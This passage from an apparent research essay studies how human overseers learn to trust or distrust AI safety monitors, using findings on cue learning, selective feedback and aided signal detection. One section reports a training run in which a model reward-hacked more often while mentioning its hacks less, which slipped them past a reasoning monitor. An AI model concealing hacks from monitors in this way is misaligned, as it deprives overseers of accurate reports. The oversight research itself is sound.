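Task information has also failed in some experiments. The largest of these was Castellan's (1972) *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, in which 972 students predicted which of two arrows would appear. The cues were a figure's shape (square or triangle) and the direction of its bars. Everyone saw the correct arrow after each of 300 trials. Most groups also saw a message every 10 or 20 trials, and for some groups this message gave the validity of each cue.

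In one version of the task, only one of the cues was useful. In the last 100 trials, students were right 74% of the time when they saw only outcomes and 73–75% when they also saw the validities. In the other version, both cues had some validity, and the figures were 71% without the validities and 67–70% with them. Always following the better cue would have given about 82% in the first version and 80% in the second, so the messages could have raised accuracy by about 8 or 9 points.

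*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation based on three experiments. With yes-or-no cues, extra feedback helps if it lets people work out which outcome each cue value predicts. Knowing that the shape cue has a validity of 0.60, for example, does not tell people whether a square means the left arrow or the right one. Overseers seldom face this problem, because they know that a flag is meant as a warning.

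Overseers could still be misled by a monitor's name. In an experiment by P. M. Miller (1971), 444 people predicted students' examination results from three other measures, whose correlations with the results were 0.48, −0.32 and 0.18. Miller told everyone these figures. Participants who also saw labels that made the figures seem implausible did worse, unless they were statisticians. Overseers may therefore trust a weak classifier too much if it is called "Sabotage Detector", even after reading its measured hit rate.

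The form of the information matters too. Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) found that people without statistical training could not use correlations and validities to improve their predictions. In a 1982 dissertation, Zellinger gave small groups either the cues' validities or only their order of importance. The order worked better, though neither affected achievement. This fits Goldsberry's finding that students who knew the exact weights did no better than those who knew only the order. Overseers may get more from a ranking, or from a statement such as "a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 90", than from a list of correlations.

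### Brehmer's argument

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer drew a pessimistic conclusion from this research in his 1980 article *In one word: Not from experience*. According to Holzworth's summary, he argued that nobody had shown that experience improves people's judgements, and that people believe it does because they misunderstand what experience is.

The argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which observations test theories but do not produce them. On this view, people bring their own hypotheses to a task and use the outcomes only to check them. In another experiment Brehmer published that year, 32 students learned positive J-shaped relationships between a cue and an outcome more easily than negative ones. Brehmer concluded that the students had built their hypotheses from memory, because hypotheses built from the outcomes should have been equally good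 in both cases.

This premise harms overseers less than it harmed Brehmer's students. People most readily assume that a higher cue value means a higher outcome value, which is true of most monitors. But overseers still have to learn how much weight each monitor deserves.

The next premise is that people test their hypotheses badly. They look for evidence that confirms what they think, ignore negative information and assume causes where there may be none. An overseer who believes the classifier is the best monitor may remember its successes and never ask what it missed. Alm and Brehmer (1982) also found that students often returned to hypotheses they had already rejected.

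Some of this may be due to the task. Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) let some of their 32 students choose which cases to see, and told some of them the average outcome for each combination of cues. Both changes helped. Students who had both changes used the best rules, though they were still not perfectly consistent in applying them. In a small experiment by Hagafors (1983), people formed more correct hypotheses and learned better when they could see the cue values laid out in order. An overseer who can look up every past task on which two monitors disagreed may therefore learn more than one who takes tasks as they arrive.

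A single outcome proves little about a rule when outcomes are uncertain, because a good rule will often fail and a bad one will often succeed. People need statistics to tell them apart. Brehmer's experiments with Kuylenstierna suggested that people cannot do these statistics in their heads, but software could do them for overseers.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The power of learning from experience* gives a more hopeful view of people's statistical abilities. In the 1960s, psychologists thought adults were good intuitive statisticians, and from the 1970s they thought the opposite. The Institute points out that the experiments had also changed, because researchers had begun to describe problems in words instead of letting people experience the events. This may explain many of the poor results from that period, but not Brehmer's, because Brehmer's students learned from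 one case after another.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data show that people improve with practice, but this does not refute Brehmer, because people without feedback also improved and may just have become more consistent. Li and Steyvers' experiment is better evidence against Brehmer's conclusion. More than half of the people whose AI gave backward confidence figures learned to reverse them, and they could only have learned this from the outcomes. People can evidently learn from experience when one strong signal has a clear meaning. Brehmer's pessimism is more convincing when people have to learn the exact weights of several noisy monitors.

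### Feedback in research on AI advice

Most experiments on people and AI give participants little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only 10 gave participants the correct answers in any condition. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials with no practice. Another review they cite found outcome feedback in only 6 of 124 studies.

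Berger and colleagues measured synergy in standard deviations. Synergy is how much better a person and an AI did together than the better of the two did alone.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback mattered was weak. It was stronger when the AI explained its answers, although the estimate of the difference ranged from about 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else could have caused the difference.

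The result for explanations still matters to overseers because a model-written review is largely an explanation. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than the better partner could have achieved alone. Overseers are in a similar position when they read persuasive reviews every day and never find out whether the reasons given were right.

### Checking only the tasks that monitors flag

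Even overseers who get outcome feedback seldom get it for every task. Investigators have limited time and spend it on flagged tasks. Psychologists call this selective feedback, because people's decisions determine which outcomes they see.

The reasoning monitor described earlier flagged 114 of 1,000 tasks, of which 16 were unsafe, and missed four other unsafe tasks. If investigators check every flag, the overseer will learn that 14% of the flags are correct. If the monitor had missed 40 unsafe tasks instead of four, its hit rate would be 29% instead of 80%, but the flagged tasks would look the same. The overseer therefore can't learn from the flagged tasks alone how far to trust the monitor when it doesn't flag a task.

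Selective feedback can also distort comparisons between monitors. Suppose the overseer investigates a task only if monitor A and at least one other monitor flag it, which was the best policy under the costs given earlier. Out of a million tasks, the overseer investigates 792 unsafe ones and 3,696 safe ones. The table shows the monitors' records on those tasks alone.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
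|---|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Hit rate on investigated tasks | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| True false-alarm rate | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate on investigated tasks | 100% | 27% | 81% |
| A flag multiplies the odds by | 90 | 7 | 2 |
| A flag appears to multiply the odds by | 1 | 2.9 | 0.84 |

Monitor A looks worthless because it flagged every task the overseer investigated, safe or unsafe. A flag from monitor C looks like slight evidence that a task is safe, because the overseer investigated tasks that C hadn't flagged only if B, a better monitor than C, had flagged them. An overseer who learned from these records would come to ignore A, the best monitor, even though every label was correct and the overseer had followed the best policy.

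The remedy is to investigate some tasks at random, whatever the monitors report, and to estimate the hit and false-alarm rates from those tasks.

Other monitors can also reveal some misses. If investigators check everything that monitor B flags, they will find unsafe tasks that monitor A missed. The share of the unsafe tasks B flags that A also flagged gives an estimate of A's hit rate, but the estimate is too high if the monitors share blind spots. In the earlier example of two reviews run on the same language model, each catches 80% of unsafe tasks, and the second misses 80% of what the first misses. Of every 80 unsafe tasks the second review catches, the first has also caught 76, so the first review's hit rate appears to be 95% instead of 80%.

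### How people fill in missing outcomes

Experiments suggest that people guess at outcomes they do not see. Robbins and Medin (1971) had 26 people choose between the two letters of a pair on each trial, and told them only whether the letter they chose was correct. The letters in some of the three pairs were correct more often than those in others. When people later chose between letters from different pairs, they preferred those from the more successful pairs. In one model that fitted the results, people guess whether the other letter would have been correct, and give that guess less weight than an outcome they have seen.

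Their guesses depend on what they believe about the task. Allmeyer and Medin (1973) told some of their 48 participants that if one letter in a pair was correct, the other was wrong, and told the rest that the two letters were independent. The first group showed a much weaker preference for letters from the better pairs, presumably because they counted each success for one letter as a failure for the other.

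An overseer who assumes that unflagged tasks are safe would make a similar mistake. They would count every missed attack as a safe task that the monitors were right not to flag, and each miss would strengthen the assumption.

Overseers' actions can also change the outcomes they learn from. In a 1981 dissertation, Camerer gave people a realistic task in which the outcomes depended on their own judgements instead of the cues, and they became overconfident in their ability to predict. Björkman and Nilsson (1982) similarly made the correct answers follow people's judgements, while the instructions implied that the cue was informative. They describe this as a condition under which people come to believe in a cue that has no validity. The same could happen to an overseer who stops an agent whenever a monitor flags it. Nobody finds out what the agent would have done, and if the company records each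 stopped task as a prevented incident, the monitor will always seem right.

### How many unsafe tasks it takes

Random checks give an unbiased record, but it grows slowly when unsafe tasks are rare. Suppose one monitor has a hit rate of 90%, another has a hit rate of 70%, and their errors are independent. After both have examined n unsafe tasks, the difference between their observed hit rates has a standard error of

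√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n)

With 60 unsafe tasks, the standard error is 0.07. The true difference of 0.20 is 2.8 times as large, so an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it. To find 60 unsafe tasks, investigators would have to check about 60,000 randomly chosen tasks if one in 1,000 is unsafe, or about 3,000 if one in 50 is.

If both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 1%, silence from the better one divides the odds of danger by about 10, compared with only about 3 for the other.

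Finding out which monitor is better takes fewer cases. After ten unsafe tasks, there is an 81% chance that the better monitor will have caught more of them, a 12% chance that the two will be tied, and a 7% chance that the worse monitor will be ahead. But if only one task in 1,000 is unsafe, a single overseer would have to check about 10,000 tasks to see ten unsafe ones, which could take years.

A company can avoid the wait by staging unsafe tasks, as OpenAI does when it tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It could use the same cases to train overseers, who would learn whether each task was actually unsafe, which they seldom find out in their regular work. The results would carry over only if real incidents resembled the staged ones.

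Laboratory research gives some reason to think the learning would last. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) trained 144 students on single cues and found no sign of forgetting after a week. In their earlier experiment with 96 students, predictions followed the cue more closely once feedback stopped, because the students made more extreme predictions. In another experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, people performed better when feedback stopped but thought they were doing worse. Overseers who finish such a course may therefore feel less sure of themselves than they should. None of these experiments tested whether people remember the weights of several cues for months.

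### Rare flags and rare successes

A monitor that rarely raises a flag gives overseers few chances to see its value. In 1,000 tasks, monitor A would raise about 11 flags and monitor C about 300. Only about one in 12 of A's flags is correct, so an overseer would have a 41% chance of reviewing 1,000 tasks without seeing a correct flag from A. That overseer would probably conclude that A raises only false alarms, although it is the best of the three monitors.

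Overseers might make this mistake even with more evidence, as Bauer's students did when they underrated the rarer of two cues. Bauer warned that disregarding valid but rare information leads to poor decisions. A dashboard could help by showing how many times more common unsafe tasks are among those a monitor flags than among all tasks, because that ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the monitor flags.

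People may also prefer a monitor that is right more often to one that is more useful. The preprint *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants. In the first, experienced participants gave advice and favoured options that were better most of the time, even when those options were worse on average. In the other four, people repeatedly chose between lotteries with unknown odds, using advice from the first study's participants and from an algorithm. Some algorithms were designed to maximise the average payoff and others to pick the option that would be better most of the time.

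Participants came to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, pushed them further towards options that were usually better. This often overturned their initial preference for one type of adviser. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was usually better.

If overseers learn in the same way, they will come to prefer monitors that rarely cause trouble. Monitor D, for example, never raises a flag. It disagrees with A only when A raises one, and D is right in 92% of those cases. Yet with the time figures used earlier, an overseer who investigates all of A's flags saves an average of about 2.3 hours per flag. The overseer would lose an hour on 11 out of 12 flags and might stop investigating them before reaching the one that saves 39 hours.

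Unlike the lottery participants, who had to discover the payoffs for themselves, an overseer already knows that a missed attack is far more serious than a wasted hour.

### When nobody learns the truth

Sometimes the overseer never finds out which tasks were unsafe, but can still notice how often each monitor agrees with the overseer's own reading of a task. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments on how people use this clue, with 360 participants in the final analysis.

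In each experiment, participants made a judgement, saw the advice of a computer-generated adviser and gave a final answer. They worked with two advisers in turn and then chose which one to consult on each new question. Some judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and others answered questions about when historical events happened. Only some of those who answered the history questions found out whether they were right. The table shows how often people chose the adviser named first, with an asterisk marking results that differ significantly from 50%.

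| | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

With feedback, people clearly preferred accurate advisers and showed no significant preference for those who agreed with them. Without it, they favoured agreeing advisers in both tasks, but favoured accurate ones only in the dots task. When they had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one, they showed no overall preference. Some people always chose the accurate adviser and others always chose the agreeing one, so a company could not predict which a particular overseer would choose.

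Agreement can reveal accuracy because two people who are usually right will usually give the same answer. If a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability a, their errors are independent and there are two possible answers, they agree with probability

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

In the dots task, people were right 71% of the time before they saw any advice. An adviser with 80% accuracy therefore agreed with them on 63% of trials, and one with 60% accuracy agreed on 54%. In the dates task, people were right only 59% of the time, and the two advisers agreed with them on 55% and 52% of questions. If people had only been guessing, every adviser would have agreed with them half the time, and they could not have used agreement to judge which adviser was more accurate.

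These differences are too small to detect quickly. By the same standard used for the 60 unsafe tasks, people would need about 540 dots trials with each adviser to tell them apart by agreement alone, but they had 60. With date questions, they would need about 2,700 and had 15. If they had known the correct answers, about 80 trials with each adviser would have been enough. So it is not surprising that people preferred accurate advisers only weakly in one task and not at all in the other.

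People also gain less from an adviser they choose for agreement, because an adviser who repeats their own opinion adds little. In the dots experiment that compared an accurate adviser with an agreeing one, the accurate adviser raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points, while the agreeing adviser lowered it by about one.

Agreement is a misleading sign of an adviser's reliability when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes, or when the adviser adjusts its advice to suit the person. An overseer who reads a monitor's review before forming an opinion can adopt the review's mistakes and so end up agreeing with them. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants always answered before they saw the advice, and overseers who want to learn from agreement should likewise form an opinion before reading the review.

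An overseer's agreement with a monitor can be a misleading sign of the monitor's reliability, even when all errors are independent, because unsafe tasks are rare. Suppose an overseer reads transcripts without looking at the monitors and finds 70% of unsafe tasks and 2% of safe ones suspicious. If one task in 1,000 is unsafe, the overseer agrees with monitor A on 97.0% of tasks and with the silent monitor D on 97.9%. D is useless, but it agrees more often because it never flags anything and the overseer rarely does.

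A better way to judge a monitor is to compare how often it flags tasks the overseer found suspicious with how often it flags all tasks. For this overseer, A flags suspicious tasks 3.7 times as often as all tasks, B 1.2 times and C about 1.03 times. These ratios rank the monitors correctly without anyone needing to know which tasks were unsafe.

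## When a monitor's validity changes

An overseer's experience with a monitor is a good guide only while the monitor performs as it did before. Its hit rate can fall permanently when developers retrain it or when the company replaces the AI being monitored. But a monitor with an unchanged hit rate will also sometimes miss several unsafe tasks close together by chance. An overseer who adjusts quickly will often lose trust in a good monitor after a chance run of misses, while one who adjusts slowly will keep trusting a monitor that has become worse.

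### Three misses in five

Suppose monitor A's hit rate falls from 90% to 60% while its false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The overseer should still take A's flags almost as seriously as before, because a flag now multiplies the odds of danger by 60 instead of 90. But the overseer should feel much less reassured when A raises no flag, because that now divides the odds by only about 2.5 instead of about 10.

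Only unsafe tasks can reveal the fall, because a monitor can't miss anything on a safe one. Suppose the overseer goes through the unsafe tasks in sets of five and stops trusting A's silences after three or more misses in a set. If the hit rate is still 90%, the chance of that happening is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.9%. If the hit rate has fallen to 60%, the same calculation gives 32%. The rule seldom condemns a good monitor, but it overlooks the fall in about two sets out of three, and on average the overseer needs about 16 unsafe tasks to catch it. The table compares this rule with two others.

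| The overseer distrusts A after | Chance if the hit rate is still 90% | Chance if it has fallen to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in 5 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 2 or more misses in 5 | 8% | 66% |
| 6 or more misses in 20 | 1.1% | 87% |

An overseer who lowers the threshold to two misses would detect the fall twice as often, but would also wrongly distrust an unchanged monitor about once in every 12 sets. The last rule does well because it uses four times as much evidence. But finding 20 unsafe tasks can take a long time, so a company that wants to notice a fall quickly would need staged cases.

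The right conclusion also depends on how likely a fall was in the first place. Three or more misses in five are 37 times as likely after the fall as before it. If the overseer had put the chance of a fall at 0.1%, the misses raise it to only 4%, but if the overseer had put it at 5%, they raise it to 66%. If the company has just given the agent a new underlying model and the overseer puts the chance at 50%, they raise it to 97%. Overseers therefore need to know when the company changes a monitor or the AI it watches.

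### How fast to adjust

Psychologists often describe gradual learning with an error-correcting rule. Here the result is 1 if the monitor catches an unsafe task and 0 if it misses one:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Li and Steyvers fitted a model to people learning about an AI's confidence, and it corrects errors in the same way. The next table shows how the learning rate affects an overseer who starts with the correct estimate of 90%. The typical error is the estimate's long-run standard deviation while the hit rate stays at 90%. The last column applies after the hit rate falls to 60%.

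| Learning rate | Estimate after one miss | Typical error if nothing changes | Unsafe tasks before the average estimate is halfway to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | 13 points | 2 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 7 points | 7 |
| 0.02 | 88% | 3 points | 35 |

With a learning rate of 0.3, a single miss makes a 90% monitor look almost as bad as a 60% one, even though a 90% monitor misses one unsafe task in ten on average. With a rate of 0.02, the overseer hardly reacts to either a chance miss or a real fall in the monitor's validity. Ten unsafe tasks after such a fall, the estimate would still average about 85%.

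O'Reilly, in *Making predictions in a changing world*, describes the problem as matching the speed of learning to the speed of change, so that a learner uses as much past data as possible without relying on outdated observations. If a monitor's hit rate is around 90% and typically drifts by one percentage point between unsafe tasks, the best learning rate is about 0.03, rising to about 0.15 if the drift is five points.

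A simple average of the whole record is the best estimate only if the monitor's hit rate never changes. Each new task has less influence on the average as the record grows, which amounts to a shrinking learning rate. Suppose a dashboard shows a 90% hit rate over 100 unsafe tasks, and the monitor's rate then falls to 60%. After 20 more unsafe tasks, the dashboard would still show 85%. A company that keeps count for its overseers should show recent results separately, or start a new count when it replaces the model.

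When changes are sudden and rare, a learner does better by adjusting quickly after signs of a change and slowly otherwise. People can do this in simple tasks. In *Consistency within change*, 219 people moved a bucket to catch particles whose usual position sometimes jumped. They corrected a larger share of their error when the position jumped and a smaller share over the next few trials.

That task gave people much clearer evidence than an overseer gets. A particle that lands far from all the earlier ones almost proves that something has changed, while one miss is only four times as likely from a 60% monitor as from a 90% one. A single miss can't justify a large correction, so the overseer has to combine weak evidence from many tasks.

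A slow decline in a monitor's validity is harder to notice than a sudden one. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* compared sudden jumps with gradual drift in two experiments and concluded that people adapted their learning appropriately to each. A reviewer objected that people often made no correction after small errors, whereas an ideal learner would nearly always make a small correction. If overseers do the same, a monitor's hit rate could fall by a point or two every month without anyone reacting.

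### When the best cue becomes the worst

Experiments with several cues come closer to an overseer's task, although none of them involved AI. In a second 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, which Holzworth summarises, 29 nurses predicted a value from three cues and learned the correct answer after each of 200 trials. For the first 100 trials, the correct weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first and third cues then swapped weights, so the best cue became useless.

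The nurses' weights were in the correct order within the first 20 trials, but after the reversal they did not match the new correct order until the third block of 20.

Part of this delay was unavoidable, because the nurses had to unlearn the old order first. Suppose a learner moves every weight 1.5% of the way to its correct value on each trial. Ignoring chance, a learner who starts with weights of zero has the right order from the first trial. After the reversal, the same learner has the wrong order for 38 trials, nearly all of the first two blocks. The nurses may therefore have learned just as fast after the change as before it. Similarly, an overseer who has learned to rely on one monitor more than another would take longer to learn the reversed ranking than a new colleague would.

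People may also react faster when a cue becomes worse than when it becomes better. Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) trained 32 undergraduates and 32 high school students on a single cue, then changed its validity by adding or removing random variation in the outcome. Participants responded faster when the variation increased than when it decreased. The size of the change had no reliable effect.

This difference could be sensible, because a few large errors are strong evidence that noise has increased, while a run of small errors can easily happen by luck. If errors follow a bell curve, an ideal learner gets about 2.5 times as much evidence per trial when their typical size doubles as when it halves. The gap is smaller for a monitor's hit rate, where a fall from 90% to 60% gives about 1.4 times as much evidence per unsafe task as a rise from 60% to 90%. Either way, overseers are likely to be slow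 to trust a monitor again after developers have fixed it, and new test results could help them regain trust sooner.

Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) studied sudden and gradual changes in three experiments in *Learning in a changing environment*. People responded to both, but the experiments found no sign that people handled them in fundamentally different ways. This differs from the conclusion about people who predicted positions directly. Sudden changes may be harder to tell from gradual ones when several cues contribute to each outcome.

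Speekenbrink and Shanks also compared two kinds of learning model. A local model predicts each new case from similar cases in memory, and a global model learns an overall relationship between the cues and the outcome. Both kinds fitted the results of the first two experiments. The third experiment, which they designed to tell the two apart, gave more support to global learning.

Whether an overseer keeps one overall record of a monitor's reliability or a separate record for each kind of task matters when the monitor gets worse on only one kind. Suppose a probe starts missing unsafe tasks with long transcripts but works as well as ever on short ones. An overseer with one overall record would trust it less on every task, giving it too little weight on short transcripts and still too much on long ones. Keeping separate records for short and long transcripts would avoid both errors.

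Speekenbrink and Shanks's participants had good insight into what they had learned, so it might be worth asking overseers which monitors seem to have changed. Older evidence is mixed. In another 1972 experiment, Bauer shifted the probabilities in a task that 192 students had learned. The shift affected their estimates of the probabilities differently from their predictions, and Bauer interpreted the estimates as sensitive to such shifts. But when van Bolhuis-Bouma and Oostlander (1972) reversed the most and least important of three cues for some of their 23 students and asked people how they had made their judgements, the answers were very general.

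### Knowing that change is possible

*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) discusses system neglect, the tendency to react to signals while taking too little account of how informative they are and how often the situation changes. People with this tendency adjust at much the same speed everywhere, which is too fast when signals are noisy and change is rare, and too slow when signals are clear and change is common. An overseer who uses a monitor's occasional misses to detect rare changes in its validity has noisy signals and rare change, and so would be more likely to see changes that haven't happened.

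The evidence for system neglect may exaggerate the errors experienced people would make. In an earlier experiment by Massey and Wu, which had 18 trials, both the quality of the signals and the chance of a change varied from trial to trial. Li and colleagues point out that this drew attention to those features but may have made it harder for people to adjust to them. Overseers who work with the same monitors for months have more time to learn how often the monitors change.

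Overseers may still need to be told that a monitor's reliability can change. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, repeated a learning experiment with different instructions that left people less sure how the task worked. Exit questionnaires showed that these participants never realised that the odds could suddenly shift. A model that allowed for such shifts explained their choices no better than simple trial-and-error learning did. An overseer who assumes that a monitor's reliability is fixed might similarly attribute every miss to chance.

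### An AI that stops mentioning its shortcuts

A monitor can lose validity even if nobody alters it, because training can change the AI it watches. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google used the run to estimate how such pressure affects reward hacking.

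During training that put pressure on the model's reasoning, words related to hacking became 61% less common, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

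Suppose an overseer had watched this model through a monitor that flagged every hack mentioned in the reasoning and nothing else. If hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks the monitor flags | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks the monitor misses | 112 | 459 |
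| Hit rate | 89% | 64% |

This is close to the fall in the worked example, but the overseer would have seen only about 10% fewer flags, all of them still correct. An overseer who had learned to trust the written reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was behaving better, even though it was hacking more and the monitor was missing four times as many hacks. A cruder monitor that only counted hacking-related words would have looked even more reassuring.

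The rule of three misses in five would not have helped an overseer who checked only flagged tasks, because that overseer would never have recorded the missed hacks. A second monitor that examined the solutions could have revealed the problem. If it found mentioned and unmentioned hacks equally often, the overseer would have seen the share of those hacks that the first monitor also caught fall from 89% to 64%. Google likewise found the change by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions.

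Replacing one model with another could have a similar effect. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability did not yet exist. An overseer whose company switched its agents to that model could have kept trusting the reasoning monitor based on its past record, with no published evidence that the record might no longer apply.

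## The overseer's own judgement, and whether a formula should do the weighting

An overseer who opens a transcript gets one more signal, their own impression of what the agent did. Like a monitor, that impression has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a d', and the overseer has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the monitors' signals. In experiments with a single automated aid, people usually give their own impression too much weight, which is one of the main arguments for letting a formula combine the signals.

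### How a flag should change the overseer's cutoff

Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent-cutoff model describes how a person judges a case with the help of a yes-or-no aid. The person forms an impression of how suspicious the case looks and acts if that suspicion exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is lower when the aid flags the case, so the person acts on weaker evidence, and higher when it doesn't.

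Measure the impression in standard deviations, with zero halfway between the average safe task and the average unsafe one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* amounts to

best cutoff = log(chance of safe / chance of unsafe) / d'

where both chances take the monitor's signal into account, the logarithm is natural and d' is the overseer's own.

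Suppose half of all tasks are unsafe, a monitor is right 93% of the time on both safe and unsafe tasks, and the overseer's d' is 1.5. The best cutoff is then log(0.07/0.93)/1.5, or −1.7, after a flag and +1.7 after a silence. The average safe task is at −0.75 on this scale, so the overseer should overrule a flag only if the task looks about one standard deviation safer than the average safe task. Likewise, the overseer should overrule a silence only if the task looks about one standard deviation less safe than the average unsafe task.

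| How the overseer uses the monitor | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 77% |
| Moves the cutoffs half as far as the formula requires | 91% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
| Moves the cutoffs the full distance | 93.5% |

An overseer who moves the cutoffs only halfway does worse than one who never opens the transcript. Perfect use of the transcript adds just half a point, because this monitor is much better than the overseer. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an aid gain most from each other when they are about equally good. If both have a d' of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d' is 2 and the person's is 1, they can reach only about 2.06.

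The overseer's reading is more useful when unsafe tasks are rare and most flags are false. Suppose one task in 1,000 is unsafe, A is the only monitor and, as before, an investigation takes one hour and a missed unsafe task takes 40 hours to repair. The best cutoff for the overseer's reading would be 2.2 without A. A flag from A lowers it to −0.8, and the absence of a flag raises it to 3.7. After a flag, the overseer should therefore dismiss only tasks that look at least slightly safer than an average safe one. This would remove almost half of A's false alarms but lose about 6% of the unsafe tasks A caught.

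### People move their cutoffs too little

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments with a total of 113 people. Participants saw images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and gave them the correct answer after every trial.

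People were right about 84% of the time working alone and about 90% with the aid, although they could have reached 93% by accepting all its answers. On average they moved their cutoffs to −0.54 and +0.60, about half the best distance of 1.19 in each direction.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's actual d' with what seven strategies would have produced.

| Strategy | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
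|---|---|
| Weight the aid's score and one's own impression by d' | +1.00 |
| Weight them equally | +0.92 |
| Move the cutoffs the best distance | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Let whichever is better decide every time | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of trials | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Following the aid on a random 93% of trials, a form of probability matching, gives the closest prediction. But people probably weren't doing this, because their answers favoured the aid much less than that strategy would produce.

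The first two strategies need a graded score from the aid. The aid gave one in two of the experiments, but the scores did not help. The aid raised people's d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments, and by 0.55 in the one where it gave only its answer. Equal weights would have done almost as well as the best ones, so difficulty in finding the right weights can't explain this. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the scores to save effort. An overseer might treat a probe's scores of 0.95 and 0.6 as the same flag.

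*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an aid of this kind were also much less efficient than people working in pairs.

The results fitted equally well with another account, in which people don't move their cutoffs at all but defer to the aid on some trials, however sure they are of their own answer. An overseer who moved the cutoffs too little would overrule a good monitor mainly when the transcript seemed clear, whereas one who deferred at random would also overrule it when they had hardly any opinion. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two accounts by varying the difficulty of the task. In the best-fitting model, people switch between the two strategies from trial to trial, so there seems to be more than one bad habit to correct.

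### The best aids suffer most

Overseers should move their cutoffs further for a more accurate aid. For an overseer with a d' of 1.5, the best distance is about 0.3 when an aid is right 60% of the time, 1.2 when it is right 85% of the time and 2.1 when it is right 96% of the time. An overseer who always moved the cutoffs by 0.3 would use the worst aid almost perfectly but lose most of the benefit of the best one.

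Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% accurate. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Even so, people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible and used the two better aids very inefficiently.

*Leaving money on the table* (2026) confirmed this with 127 people and also varied task difficulty. People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The formula divides by the person's own d', so a harder task requires a larger adjustment, which people apparently fail to make.

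With worthless aids, people make the opposite error and rely on them too much. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people kept responding to warnings that had no relation to the truth. Together, these results resemble those from cue learning, where people gave cues weights that were too similar. An overseer would probably put too little trust in monitor A and too much in one that flags tasks by coin toss.

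Most of these experiments gave each person one aid at a time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment that randomly mixed cues of different reliability, as a dashboard with several monitors would. Reliability then affected people's performance less than it had when each level came in its own block of trials. An overseer who receives flags from good and bad monitors in no particular order may find it harder to treat the two kinds of flag differently.

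More realistic tasks have not produced better results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people with an aid fell even further short of the ideal than people in abstract tasks had. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that an aid significantly improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners. The screeners started with a much higher d' (2.31, against 1.32 for novices), so they may have had little to gain from the aid. The difference in benefit between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

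### Overconfidence or distrust

People might rely too little on a good aid because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the hypothesis that people do the task themselves when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the system. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the two errors separately.

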